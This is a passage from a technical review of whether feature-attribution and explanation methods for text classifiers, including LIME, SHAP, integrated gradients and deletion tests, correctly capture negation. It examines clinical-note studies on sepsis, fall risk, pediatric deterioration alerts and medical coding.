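5. Label a document "septic" if its infection term is not negated and at least two of the signs are not negated. Label all other documents "non-septic".

The rule labelled 49% of the documents septic. A classifier that recognised the terms but ignored negation would do best by calling all 50,000 documents with terms septic, which would be right about 78% of the time over the whole collection. Sushil and colleagues trained four LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and the least accurate was right on 92.0% of test documents. The most accurate reached 96.5%, according to a poster on the same work by Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, *Rule induction for global explanation of neural classifiers*. The networks had therefore learned to tell most negated terms from the others.

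The networks may have classified the documents without using the negation cues. Because the documents reuse sentences from a fixed pool, the same sentence could appear in both training and test documents. A network could then learn that a sentence with the word "paracentesis" (draining fluid from the abdomen) tends to go with a non-septic label, and never use the "negative for infection" that follows.

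For each document, Sushil and colleagues defined a gold set of important words: all the infection and inflammation terms, and any negation markers that CLAMP had found. In "No signs of infection were found", the gold words are "no", "signs", "of" and "infection". If a document had k gold words, they took the k words with the highest absolute scores and counted how many were in the gold set. They left out documents without any infection or inflammation terms.

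Gradient times input, the best of the three pooling rules compared, recovered 50.2% of the gold words in one network, and 35.4% and 36.1% in two others. In the most accurate network, it recovered only about half as many as in the first. Ten words picked at random would include about 7% of the gold set, assuming that sentences average nine words and a document therefore has about 150.

The explanation method is only partly responsible for the low shares. Sushil and colleagues point out that "no" and "infection" might be enough to recognise "no signs of infection", although the gold set also includes "signs" and "of". They suggest that the most accurate network did well by using words outside the gold set. The labelling rule also makes many gold words unnecessary. A document with a negated infection is labelled non-septic whatever else it reports, so an explanation could faithfully leave out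 all six signs of inflammation.

For negation, the larger problem is that the paper reports a single figure for all gold words. A typical document has about nine words from infection and inflammation terms and perhaps a few negation markers, so a method could recover half of the gold words without finding any negation markers.

In one example, gradient times input found the negation cue. The document contained the sentence "paracentesis negative for infection", and the network correctly predicted "non-septic". The method gave high positive scores, meaning evidence for the predicted class, to "negative" and "infection", and negative scores to "altered mental status" and "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). These scores match the labelling rule.

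Even these scores would be hard to interpret without the sentence. "Infection" appears as evidence that the patient does not have sepsis, which makes sense only when read with "negative". Sushil and colleagues therefore went on to score short sequences of words.

### Rules made from short sequences

The UNRAVEL method uses skipgrams, which are sequences of one to four words that may skip up to two words in between. For example, "no infection" is a skipgram of "no signs of infection". A skipgram's score is the average score of its words. UNRAVEL keeps the 50 most important skipgrams in each document, and then the 5,000 with the highest total importance across the training documents. It sorts their scores into five levels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, with zero for a skipgram that is absent. A standard program then learns if-then rules that predict the network's output from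 these levels.

The main test of such rules is fidelity, meaning how well they reproduce the network's predictions on new documents. Sushil and colleagues measured it with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. For comparison, they also learned rules from the presence or absence of common skipgrams, without using gradients.

| Network (hidden units, embedding size) | UNRAVEL, skipgrams | UNRAVEL, single words | No gradients | Rules in the skipgram version |
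|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 98.9% | 98.8% | 75.7% | 32 |
| 100, 50 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 77.7% | 13 |
| 50, 100 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 83.2% | 2 |
| 50, 50 | 98.2% | 97.2% | 84.3% | 49 |

The comparison with the last method gives UNRAVEL an advantage, because its rules use importance scores from the network itself. Those scores are calculated for the class the network predicted, so their signs may reveal the prediction. This could explain how two rules reproduced one network almost perfectly. The rules describe the network's gradients as well as its input text, so nobody could apply them to a new note without running the network first.

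High fidelity also does not show that the rules captured negation, since single words did about as well as skipgrams. But skipgram rules can show a reader what is negated. One rule for the most accurate network predicts "septic" if "infection", "hyperglycemia" and "altered" all have strongly positive scores and phrases such as "no infection" and "negative infection" are absent. It matched all 17,466 training documents it applied to, and it closely resembles the labelling rule, which requires an infection, two signs of inflammation and no negated infection. A rule from the single-word version predicts "non-septic" if "no" has a strongly positive score, "mental" has a negative one, and "urinary" and "bacterial" are absent. It was right for 1,277 of 1,345 documents, but a reader cannot tell from it what "no" negates.

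The explanations recovered only part of the labelling rule. The "septic" rule lists ways of negating an infection, but not hyperglycemia or an altered mental state. Another rule predicts "non-septic" when five terms, including "meningitis" and "tachypnea" (fast breathing), are absent. It covers 16,015 training documents, very close to the 16,000 (80% of 20,000) that should have been built without any terms, so it probably identifies those documents and has nothing to do with negation.

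Sushil and colleagues also explained classifiers trained on real MIMIC-III notes, where they did not know the correct answer. For discharge notes, 16 rules reached a fidelity of 97.9%, compared with 61.7% for 825 rules learned without gradients. The first rule predicts sepsis from the phrase "sepsis major surgical", apparently because a heading that begins "Major surgical" follows the patient's main complaint. The classifier relied partly on a diagnosis already in the note. On other kinds of notes, which mention sepsis less often, fidelity fell to 77.3% and the number of rules rose to 196.

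### Known classifiers and interactions

A tester who builds a classifier by hand knows how it works. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of such classifiers. In one, a yes-or-no feature switches the weight of another feature between two values. If the weight is 1 when the yes-or-no feature is off and 0 when it is on, this classifier is the same as classifier B from the worked example, which outputs 1 for "at risk for fall" and 0 when "not" is added.

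Even when we know how a classifier works, the correct scores depend on how we define importance. *XAI-Units* defines the correct scores by resetting features to a baseline of zero. If the tester resets one feature at a time, the correct scores for classifier B are 0 for the phrase and −1 for "not", the same scores occlusion gives. Shapley values of +1/2 and −1/2 would count as wrong, even though they follow from another equally explicit definition of importance. It would be fairer to test whether the explanation identifies what the classifier does, such as which words it combines.

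Jumelet and Zuidema tested this for methods that score pairs of features. The basic measure of interaction for two features is:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

For classifier B, the interaction between the phrase and "not" is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. For classifier A, which ignores "not", it is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Classifiers C and D from the worked example had identical scores for single features, but their interactions differ. The interaction is 0 for C, which treats "not" as separate evidence, and −0.4 for D, which uses "not" only to cancel the phrase.

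The Shapley interaction index averages this difference over different sets of other words. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant with additional mathematical properties. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice, the second time to the scores from the first, to measure how much one word contributes to another word's score. Two simpler methods measure the effect of the pair as a whole. Group ablation removes both words from the full text, and Archipelago adds both to the baseline. For classifier B, both methods give "not" and the phrase a joint score of 0. This correctly shows that the negated phrase leaves the risk unchanged, but it does not show that "not" cancelled the phrase's effect.

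Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks on artificial languages with simple grammars until the networks made no errors, and so had very probably learned the grammar. In the first language, a string is correct if its first two symbols match, and in the second, if its round and square brackets are properly nested. They then checked how highly each method ranked the pairs of symbols that the grammar links, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives about 0.5.

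They also trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, then checked whether each word interacted strongly with the word it depends on grammatically.

| Method | Matching symbols, zero baseline | Matching symbols, baseline of correct strings | Brackets, zero baseline | Brackets, swapped types as baseline | English, zero baseline | English, padding baseline |
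|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |

The choice of baseline affected the results as much as the choice of method. On the bracket language, the Shapley interaction index was close to random with a baseline of zeros and perfect when the baseline swapped round brackets for square ones. Archipelago did badly in all the tests shown, but scored 1.00 on matching symbols when the baseline came from incorrect strings. English has no obvious equivalent of swapping bracket types, so a developer could not simply reuse the best baseline.

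The pattern was different for English, where the zero baseline produced some of the best scores despite being mediocre for brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the "Attribution Generalisation problem", meaning that success on a small artificial task may not predict success on a real language model. They no longer knew the correct answer with RoBERTa, and they add that it may have relied on grammatical links less than they expected, which would lower the scores even if the methods worked.

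Grammatical links would also be an imperfect guide to negation. In "not considered to be at risk for fall", "not" depends on "considered" rather than on "risk" or "fall", so a method that recovered the grammar perfectly could still leave "not" and "fall" unconnected.

### Planted shortcuts

Another approach keeps the real text and adds an artificial clue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted special tokens into film reviews and online comments and assigned labels based on those tokens. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post of the same title about this work, give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". The label is 0 when "zeroa" comes before "onea" and 1 when the order is reversed, regardless of the rest of the review.

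Bastings and colleagues checked that the classifier had learned the shortcut by testing it on texts that all contained a shortcut. It was at least 99.7% accurate. A second classifier, trained only on the original data, was right half the time on the same texts, so no other words could have revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the first classifier was nearly as accurate as the second. This evidence is stronger than that from the sepsis experiment because it rules out other clues in the text.

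The version closest to negation is "token in context", where a token indicates the label only if a second special token appears in the same text. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the two planted tokens that a method ranked in its top two. A precision of 0.5 often means that the method found only one of them. The table shows the results for this version, with the same type of settings for both networks.

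| Method | BERT, short reviews | BERT, long reviews | BERT, comments | LSTM, short reviews | LSTM, long reviews | LSTM, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

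The L2 norm of the gradient was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's design makes its gradients less noisy. Sushil and colleagues also found that gradient times input beat the L2 norm, but they tested only LSTMs, so the two studies are consistent. A hospital that replaced an LSTM with a BERT model would have to choose its explanation method again. The results come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

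On the LSTM, gradient times input found a single planted token every time, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 with two planted tokens. This matters for negation, which always involves at least two words.

Negated phrases may be even harder to recover than the planted pair. The classifier needs both planted tokens, so removing either one changes its output. In "not at risk for fall", a classifier that handles negation correctly changes its output if "not" is removed, but hardly at all if "at risk for fall" is removed. A gradient method could therefore find both planted tokens but highlight only "not" in the fall sentence.

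### Minimal pairs

Comparing the classifier's outputs on a minimal pair, such as the fall sentence with and without "not", shows whether the classifier responds to the negation and requires no artificial words.

A pair of sentences with and without "not" does not directly give the correct score for every word. If the tester compares each method's score for "not" with the change in output when "not" is removed, occlusion will always match perfectly, because occlusion defines the score as that change. A better design uses the pairs to sort classifiers or sentences by whether negation affects the output. The tester can then check whether the explanations differ between the two groups.

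Few tests from 2025 and 2026 score explanations on negated minimal pairs. A closely related paper, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), tests SHAP scores for features inside a language model. Its main experiments on ordinary sentences can produce faithfulness scores near zero, which the paper notes could mean either that the explanations are unfaithful or that the test can't detect faithfulness. To distinguish between these, it uses pairs where the correct direction of change is known, made by taking sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deleting that word. A second such word would convey the sentiment on its own and hide the effect of the deletion.

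The deleted words in these pairs express sentiment, and the paper assumes that deleting a positive word makes the output less favourable. But deleting "superb" from "not superb" could make a review more favourable, so a tester who used a list of positive words without checking for negation would mark a correct explanation as wrong.

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines negation in a model that matches chest X-rays with written descriptions. The paper measured how much a negation word contributed to the match for a description involving pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The word's share was 0.107 in the original model, 0.112 after further training, and 0.127 after training on pairs of images and texts with opposite meanings. The paper takes the rise as a sign that the model handled negation better. But the increase is small, and a larger share does not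 show that the model applied the word to the right finding. A minimal-pair test would check whether removing the negation raised the match for X-rays that show fluid and lowered it for those that do not.

### Deletion tests

Most evaluations of explanations do not use a known answer at all. In a deletion test, the tester removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the output changes. A large change counts as evidence of faithfulness. The two standard versions are comprehensiveness, which measures the change after removing the top words, and sufficiency, which measures the change after removing everything else:

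comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top words alone)

Here f is the probability of the class the classifier predicted. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is a sufficiency value near zero.

These tests can distinguish the two invented fall classifiers if the explanation highlights only "at risk for fall". Classifier A predicts high risk, and removing the phrase cancels that prediction, so comprehensiveness is 1. Classifier B predicts low risk, and removing the phrase makes no difference, so comprehensiveness is 0. Comprehensiveness therefore correctly supports the highlight only for A.

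A more complete explanation can score lower on comprehensiveness. If an explanation of classifier B highlights both "not" and "at risk for fall", removing these words leaves no mention of risk, so B still predicts a low risk and comprehensiveness is 0. An explanation that highlighted "not" and the irrelevant word "considered" would score 1, because "at risk for fall" would remain without its negation. Explanations can therefore average high on a deletion test despite handling negated phrases poorly, or average low despite identifying them completely.

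Newer versions of the test change how much text the tester removes but have the same difficulty with negated phrases. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) pairs such a test with examples of highlighted reviews. In a positive review, Grad-ELLM selected the phrase "never boring", while other methods were less consistent in selecting the main positive words. Selecting the whole phrase makes the display easier to understand, but the example alone does not show how the model used "never".

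### Natural replacements for masked words

Deletion tests also produce unnatural text, the same problem that affects occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the deleted words with new ones that keep the sentence fluent. They used a second language model, the editor, which they had trained to fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. The test has four steps:

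1. Run the classifier and rank the words by importance with the method under test.
2. Mask the top 10% of the words.
3. Ask the editor to fill the gaps so that the text fits the classifier's second choice of label, such as "negative" for a favourable review.
4. If the classifier's prediction does not change, mask another 10% and try again, up to a limit of 50%.

The method that needs the fewest masked words counts as the most faithful. In the fall sentence, a method that ranked "not" first might need only one masked word, since replacing "not" with "now" gives "now considered to be at risk for fall". A method that ranked "fall" first might need more, or the editor might report a risk in a different way.

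Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first checked whether the edited text was natural. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the classifier's language model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For a Gemma model trained to follow instructions, 93% to 99.8% of film reviews were out-of-distribution when mask or unknown-word tokens replaced the important words. Erasing the words instead lowered this to 20% to 81%, depending on the explanation method, and using the researchers' three editors lowered it to 1% to 11%. For a Gemma model trained further on the reviews, at most 2.3% were out-of-distribution with any of the replacements.

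The choice of replacement also affected which explanation method looked best. For the instruction-following model, rankings of the methods agreed well across the three editors but poorly across the other kinds of replacement. A deletion test with mask tokens may therefore reflect how such a model reacts to broken text more than how good the explanations are.

The next table gives the average share of words each method had to mask in short film reviews, with one of the editors. Reviews whose prediction never changed count as 50%.

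| Method | Gemma with task training | Gemma trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random choice | 44.6% | 44.8% |

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were hardly better than random choice, and integrated gradients was slightly worse for the first model. Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. With the instruction-following model, the two other gradient methods and occlusion lost more than half of their lead over random choice. On news articles, no method consistently beat random choice for that model.

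The test measures where a small edit can change the prediction, which is not quite the same as measuring which words produced it. An editor can fill the gap left by an unimportant word with strong new evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit a shortcut in the classifier. For example, if a fall classifier reacts to the word "sedated", the editor could put that word in any gap and change the prediction without touching the negation. The researchers did not report results for negated sentences separately, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for those sentences.

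## How do the explanations behave on real clinical notes?

Studies of explanations on real hospital notes seldom report separate results for negated phrases. Most evidence about negation comes from individual examples and from how researchers treat words such as "no". Nobody knows in advance which words a classifier should use in a real note, so researchers judge explanations by deleting words, looking for sensible medical terms, or comparing the highlights with passages that experts marked.

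### Common words at the top of the list

Miok and colleagues used 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. They trained ModernBERT to predict whether a patient stayed in hospital longer than the group's median and then explained its predictions with LIME. None of their three demonstrations tested negation.

In the first test, the researchers took 20 summaries and removed the ten words with the highest LIME scores, one at a time. The classifier's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two words and hardly changed after the first three or four. Removing random words caused a more gradual decline. The researchers warn that a long list of highlighted words encourages readers to over-interpret the lower-ranked ones.

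The words removed in the flat part of the curve may still be important, because when words interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others have already been removed. In the invented review "not superb", removing "not" raises the output by 70 percentage points, but by only 10 if "superb" is already gone. A negation cue that ranks below the phrase it negates can therefore look unimportant in this test.

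The second demonstration collected the top ten words from each of 20 explanations. Underscores, numbers and the words "no", "and" and "Your" were among the most frequent. Miok and colleagues call these non-informative and say they score highly because of their frequency or position in the note.

Some of these tokens may help predict length of stay. MIMIC-IV replaces names, dates and other identifying details with underscores, and longer stays may produce more underscores. "No" is even harder to dismiss as uninformative. The classifier may use it to interpret the symptom that follows, or may treat a long list of denied symptoms as a sign of an uncomplicated stay. "No" may also score highly because LIME usually removes every "no" in the note at once, which could make a dozen denied symptoms look like reported ones. Deleting one "no" at a time would help distinguish these explanations, but the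 study did not do this.

For the third demonstration, the researchers wrote a short note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain and made 500 copies with words masked at random. The classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17.2%), including some with only ten words left. One copy that had lost most of its grammar scored 0.778. LIME fits its scores to outputs like these, so Miok and colleagues see the result as evidence of a fundamental flaw in methods that delete words.

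This is weaker evidence than it seems. The classifier had been trained only on patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unlike its training data. The paper also gives no score for the complete note, so readers cannot tell how much the masking changed the prediction. The note contains no negation cue either, so the demonstration cannot show what happens when LIME removes "no" but leaves the symptom.

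### What happens when a filter removes "no"

Miok and colleagues then removed common words, numbers and symbols from their list of top words. The new list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral" (relating to the tubes between the kidneys and the bladder). These words look more like medical reasoning, but a reader cannot tell whether "pain" came from "severe pain" or "no pain".

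The paper warns that filtering can discard expressions that make sense only in context, and suggests detecting multi-word terms first. That would keep "chest pain" together, but it would not necessarily keep the "no" in front of it.

Standard lists of common words usually include "no" and "not" but leave out "denies" and "negative". A display that hides the listed words could therefore show "denies pain" in full in one note but only "pain" from "no pain" in another.

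The damage depends on where developers apply the filter. The table uses classifier B, the invented classifier that outputs 1 for "at risk for fall" and 0 when "not" is added. The scores come from LIME with equal weights.

| Where developers filter out "not" | Score for "at risk for fall" | Output for the full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | +1/2, with −1/2 for "not" | 0 |
| The display | +1/2, with the −1/2 for "not" hidden | 0 |
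| The list of words that LIME may remove | 0 | 0 |
| The classifier's input | +1 | 1 |

Filtering the classifier's input does the most harm, because the classifier then flags the patient. Filtering the list of words that LIME may remove helps, because "not" then stays in every copy and LIME measures the phrase's effect when it is negated. That effect would be zero for classifier B and still +1 for classifier A, which ignores "not", so the score would show which classifier handles the negation. For classifier B, a reader would still not see "not" coloured, but would no longer see the denied risk coloured as evidence for a fall.

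Another option is to filter whole mentions. Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) filtered discharge summaries before assigning medical codes. They used one program to find medical terms and another to classify how the text describes each one, for example as present or absent. Their coding model performed nearly as well as one given the full text, using only 22% of the content. Such a filter can discard "no pneumonia" as a unit, whereas removing common words would discard "no" and keep "pneumonia". But filtering out whole mentions might remove information useful for predicting falls if nurses record denials mainly for frail patients.

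### Reducing a note to keywords

In an earlier study of the same 467 patients, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, reduced each note to keywords before classifying it. They used a program called RaKUn, which works in five steps:

1. Build a network that links each word to the word that follows it, with stronger links for more frequent pairs.
2. Merge words with similar spellings, such as misspellings and different forms of a word.
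3. Score each word by how often it lies on the shortest path between two other words.
4. Join neighbouring high-scoring words into phrases of two or three words.
5. Sort the words and phrases by score, keep at most 512 of them and string them together as the new text.

The researchers do not discuss negation. They set a minimum word length of three letters, which excludes "no". "Not" and "denies" are long enough to be included, and may score well because they link to many different words. But sorting by score destroys the original word order, so "Not considered to be at risk for fall" might become "risk", "fall", "considered" and "not", scattered among words from the rest of the note. A negation would remain readable only if the cue and the negated term ended up in the same phrase, such as "denies dizziness".

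Even so, the keyword versions produced better predictions. The table gives averages over five rounds of training and testing, with the same length limit for both kinds of input.

| Tokens the classifier could read | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, keywords | F1, original text | F1, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.1% | 66.4% | 0.443 | 0.686 |
| 100 | 62.3% | 68.8% | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| 512 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 0.665 | 0.767 |
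| 1,024 | 67.5% | 73.9% | 0.690 | 0.743 |

*TT-XAI* attributes the gains to the removal of redundant and irrelevant text. But many of the notes were longer than 6,000 tokens, so the classifier given the original text processed only part of them, while the keywords came from the whole note. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of removing words and covering more of the note, and it does not show that the lost negations were useless. Losing negations also did fairly little harm in this task. A word like "dialysis" may suggest a long stay in almost any context, while "fall" in a nursing note often appears in a denial or on a form.

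The study also changed LIME to remove only the keywords and the terms found by Med7, a program that mainly recognises medication details. To compare this focused version with ordinary LIME, the researchers removed the top-ranked words from 20 correctly classified long-stay notes and measured the area under the curve of predicted probabilities. A smaller area means the prediction fell faster. The area was 0.668 for the focused version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME, so the focused version was better at finding words that changed the prediction.

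"No" cannot be a keyword, so it stays in every altered copy, which is the helpful case in the earlier table. "Not" may be a keyword, in which case LIME may remove it. The focused version could therefore give "pain" different scores in "no pain" and "not in pain" even if the classifier treated the two phrases identically.

### Explaining an alert with a second model

Some alerts come from models that do not use notes. The pediatric Calculated Assessment of Risk and Triage (pCART) estimates whether a child on an ordinary ward will need intensive care within 12 hours. According to *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children*, it uses age, vital signs and laboratory results, and has an AUC of 0.84.

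*Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes the pCART Explainer, which adds highlighted notes to alerts from the pCART risk model. Mayampurath, Carey and colleagues (2022) had presented an earlier version at a conference. The 2025 study used 39,406 admissions to a children's hospital in Wisconsin. The researchers trained a separate neural network to predict whether pCART would flag a patient, using the notes from the 12 hours before each pCART score. They then used the network's attention weights to highlight phrases, including "rapid breathing", "distension", "grunting" and "fall risk".

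These phrases cannot be the reasons for pCART's alert, because pCART never receives the notes. If a child's breathing rate rises, pCART may react to the measurement while the second model reacts to a nurse's words "rapid breathing". The highlighted phrase then happens to match a likely cause of the alert. "Fall risk" has no such counterpart among vital signs and laboratory results. Deleting it from the note could not change the alert, though it might change the second model's prediction. Even if a faulty sensor had triggered the alert, the display could still show convincing phrases from the notes.

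LIME also fits a second model, but it does so by changing the original classifier's input and recording the output. The pCART Explainer learns only which notes tend to accompany alerts. Its AUC for predicting alerts was 0.805, so for some alerts it must highlight phrases in notes from which it would not have predicted an alert.

The highlights may still help a doctor understand a child's condition quickly, as the study intends. The study describes the sample phrases as having excellent "face validity", meaning they look sensible to experts, but its abstract reports no test of negated phrases. A highlighted "fall risk" could come from "high fall risk", "not a fall risk" or the heading of a routine form, and attention weights cannot mark any of these as reassuring.

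An older example shows a similar gap between a prediction and its highlights. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* describes a patient whose record contained 175,639 data points. One day after admission, the model estimated a 19.9% risk of death, and the patient died nine days later. The highlights included a nurse's record of a high risk of pressure ulcers, which, like a record of fall risk, may be a sign of general frailty. For this demonstration, the researchers trained separate models on notes and on other kinds of data, so the highlighted notes were not weighed against the patient's measurements.

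A single model can instead use both kinds of data. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025) trained such models on data from 284,302 adult patients in Chicago and tested them on data from 248,055 in Wisconsin. The program cTAKES first converted medical terms in the notes into codes, such as C0018681 for "headache". The researchers then applied integrated gradients to one of the models, and the most important codes included those for "chemotherapy", "dialysis procedure" and the instruction "NPO – nothing by mouth".

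These scores describe the model that made the predictions, but they don't show how it treated negation. In describing their method, the researchers don't say what happened to negated terms. If "denies headache" and "severe headache" both became C0018681, the model could not tell them apart, and no explanation of the model could recover the difference. The scores are also global. The researchers summed them over 5,000 patients and gave more weight to rarer codes, so a code that raised the predicted risk for some patients and lowered it for others could end up with a score near zero.

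The notes added little to the predictions. The model explained with integrated gradients had an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.870 for a model without notes. The highlighted words might still give a clinician useful background.

### Infidelity and sensitivity

Researchers can measure how well the scores predict the classifier's behaviour and how stable they are, instead of asking whether the highlights look sensible. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (Naylor, French and colleagues, 2021) is an early clinical example. It used van Aken and colleagues' task of predicting deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes.

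Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = average of [Σ Iⱼaⱼ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here x is the text as a list of numbers, I is a random change subtracted from it, and aⱼ is the score for the j-th number. The sum is the change the scores predict, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Perfect scores would have an infidelity of zero.

Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when the text changes slightly. Naylor and colleagues used a version called the local Lipschitz estimate:

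sensitivity = max over nearby texts x′ of ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The numerator is the distance between the two lists of scores, and the denominator is the distance between the two texts. A low value means that similar texts get similar explanations.

For a negated phrase, infidelity depends heavily on the kind of change made to the input. The next table shows infidelity for classifier B on the fall sentence. Occlusion gives 0 to the phrase and −1 to "not", while Shapley values give them +1/2 and −1/2. In the second row, R and N in the formula R(1 − N) can take any real value, not just 0 and 1.

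| Change to the input | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the phrase, "not" or both, equally often | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0051 |

Shapley values score better when the tester removes whole words, and occlusion scores far better when the tester uses small amounts of noise. Naylor and colleagues used noise, so their version of the measure would tend to favour explanations that assign all the importance to "not".

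The study compared four main classifiers. Logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine (EBM) are simple enough that a program can read the true effect of each word directly from the model. The random forest combines many decision trees, and BigBird is a relative of BERT designed for long texts.

| Classifier and its AUC | Explanation | Infidelity × 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
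| Logistic regression, 0.811 | True effects | 1.92 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression, 0.811 | SHAP | 1.84 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, 0.811 | LIME | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| EBM, 0.765 | True effects | 3.59 | 2.10 |
| EBM, 0.765 | SHAP | 3.33 | 0.40 |
| EBM, 0.765 | LIME | 3.48 | 0.67 |
| Random forest, 0.793 | SHAP | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| BigBird, 0.836 | Integrated gradients | 34.4 | 21.5 |
| BigBird, 0.836 | Plain gradient | 64.3 | 32.8 |

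BigBird made the best predictions but had by far the worst explanations by both measures. But the comparison between classifiers is shaky because BigBird uses embeddings and the other classifiers use weighted word counts, so the same amount of change does not mean the same thing for both.

More seriously, SHAP had lower infidelity than the true effects for both simple classifiers, and the true effects had the worst sensitivity. A measure that ranks an approximation above the correct answer is a poor guide to faithfulness. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and recommend more work on applying the measure to text.

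Directly comparing the explanations with the true effects was more informative. For the logistic regression on one note, SHAP's list of top words matched the true list almost exactly. LIME's list included only two words from the true list, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive").

The sensitivity test could penalise an explanation for correctly reflecting negation. The researchers created nearby texts by replacing about a tenth of the words with others that had similar embeddings. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, so a replacement might turn "with" into "without". A good explanation should then change considerably, but the test would count this as instability.

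Naylor and colleagues did not test negation, but it appears in their example note about a 77-year-old man who was unresponsive after a fall. The note records "No eye opening" in response to pressure on his breastbone, which is a bad sign. Reassuringly, he was also negative for Battle's sign, a bruise behind the ear that suggests a skull fracture. A negation can therefore indicate a higher or lower risk of death within the same note, depending on what it negates, so no single score for negation words could describe both effects.

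### Evidence marked by medical coders

Researchers can also compare highlights with passages that experts marked in advance. The largest body of such work is on medical coding, in which hospital staff assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for diagnoses and procedures, mainly for billing.

*MDACE* (2023) provides records from 302 hospital admissions in which professional coders marked the evidence for each code. One team marked enough evidence to justify a code, and another marked all of it. The marked passages average about two tokens, such as "Atrial fibrillation". For a kidney failure code, the coders marked "Acute Renal Failure". A model's attention weights picked out "Renal", "renal" and "creatinine", while a model trained on the coders' evidence picked out the whole phrase.

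Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, set out to get similar results without training on marked evidence, which is expensive to produce. They trained coding models to be less affected by small changes to the input, and introduced an explanation method called AttInGrad. It multiplies each token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input:

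aₜ = αₜ · ‖eₜ ⊙ ∇f(eₜ)‖₂

The symbol ⊙ means that the method multiplies the two lists number by number before taking the L2 norm. Since neither factor can be negative, AttInGrad cannot mark "no" as evidence against a code. Edin and colleagues report explanations as good as or better than those from a model trained on marked evidence. Training a model to ignore small changes might also make it less responsive to a short word like "no", which a test with minimal pairs could detect.

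*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined these models on 61 discharge summaries with 586 pieces of marked evidence. The best model's explanation included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, but exact matches were much less common. In about half of the cases with no match, the explanation still contained an equivalent expression from elsewhere in the note.

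An overlap of one token is a low standard for a reader who needs context. Beckh and colleagues argue that it is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the text. This seems reasonable for someone who will read the whole sentence, but it would not be enough for a nurse who reads only the coloured words. The 80% also includes codes that the model failed to assign. The model correctly assigned only 374 of the 586 codes, so more than a third of the explanations were for codes a user would never have seen.

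The study did not examine negation, and its data are poorly suited to doing so. Coders mark evidence only for the codes that apply to a patient, so a denied condition normally has no code and no marked evidence. If a model wrongly assigns a pneumonia code to a note that says "no evidence of pneumonia", there is no marked evidence to compare its explanation with. Negation errors would be easiest to find in such false positives. Beckh and colleagues note that the evaluation leaves all of them out, and recommend at least reporting how many there are.

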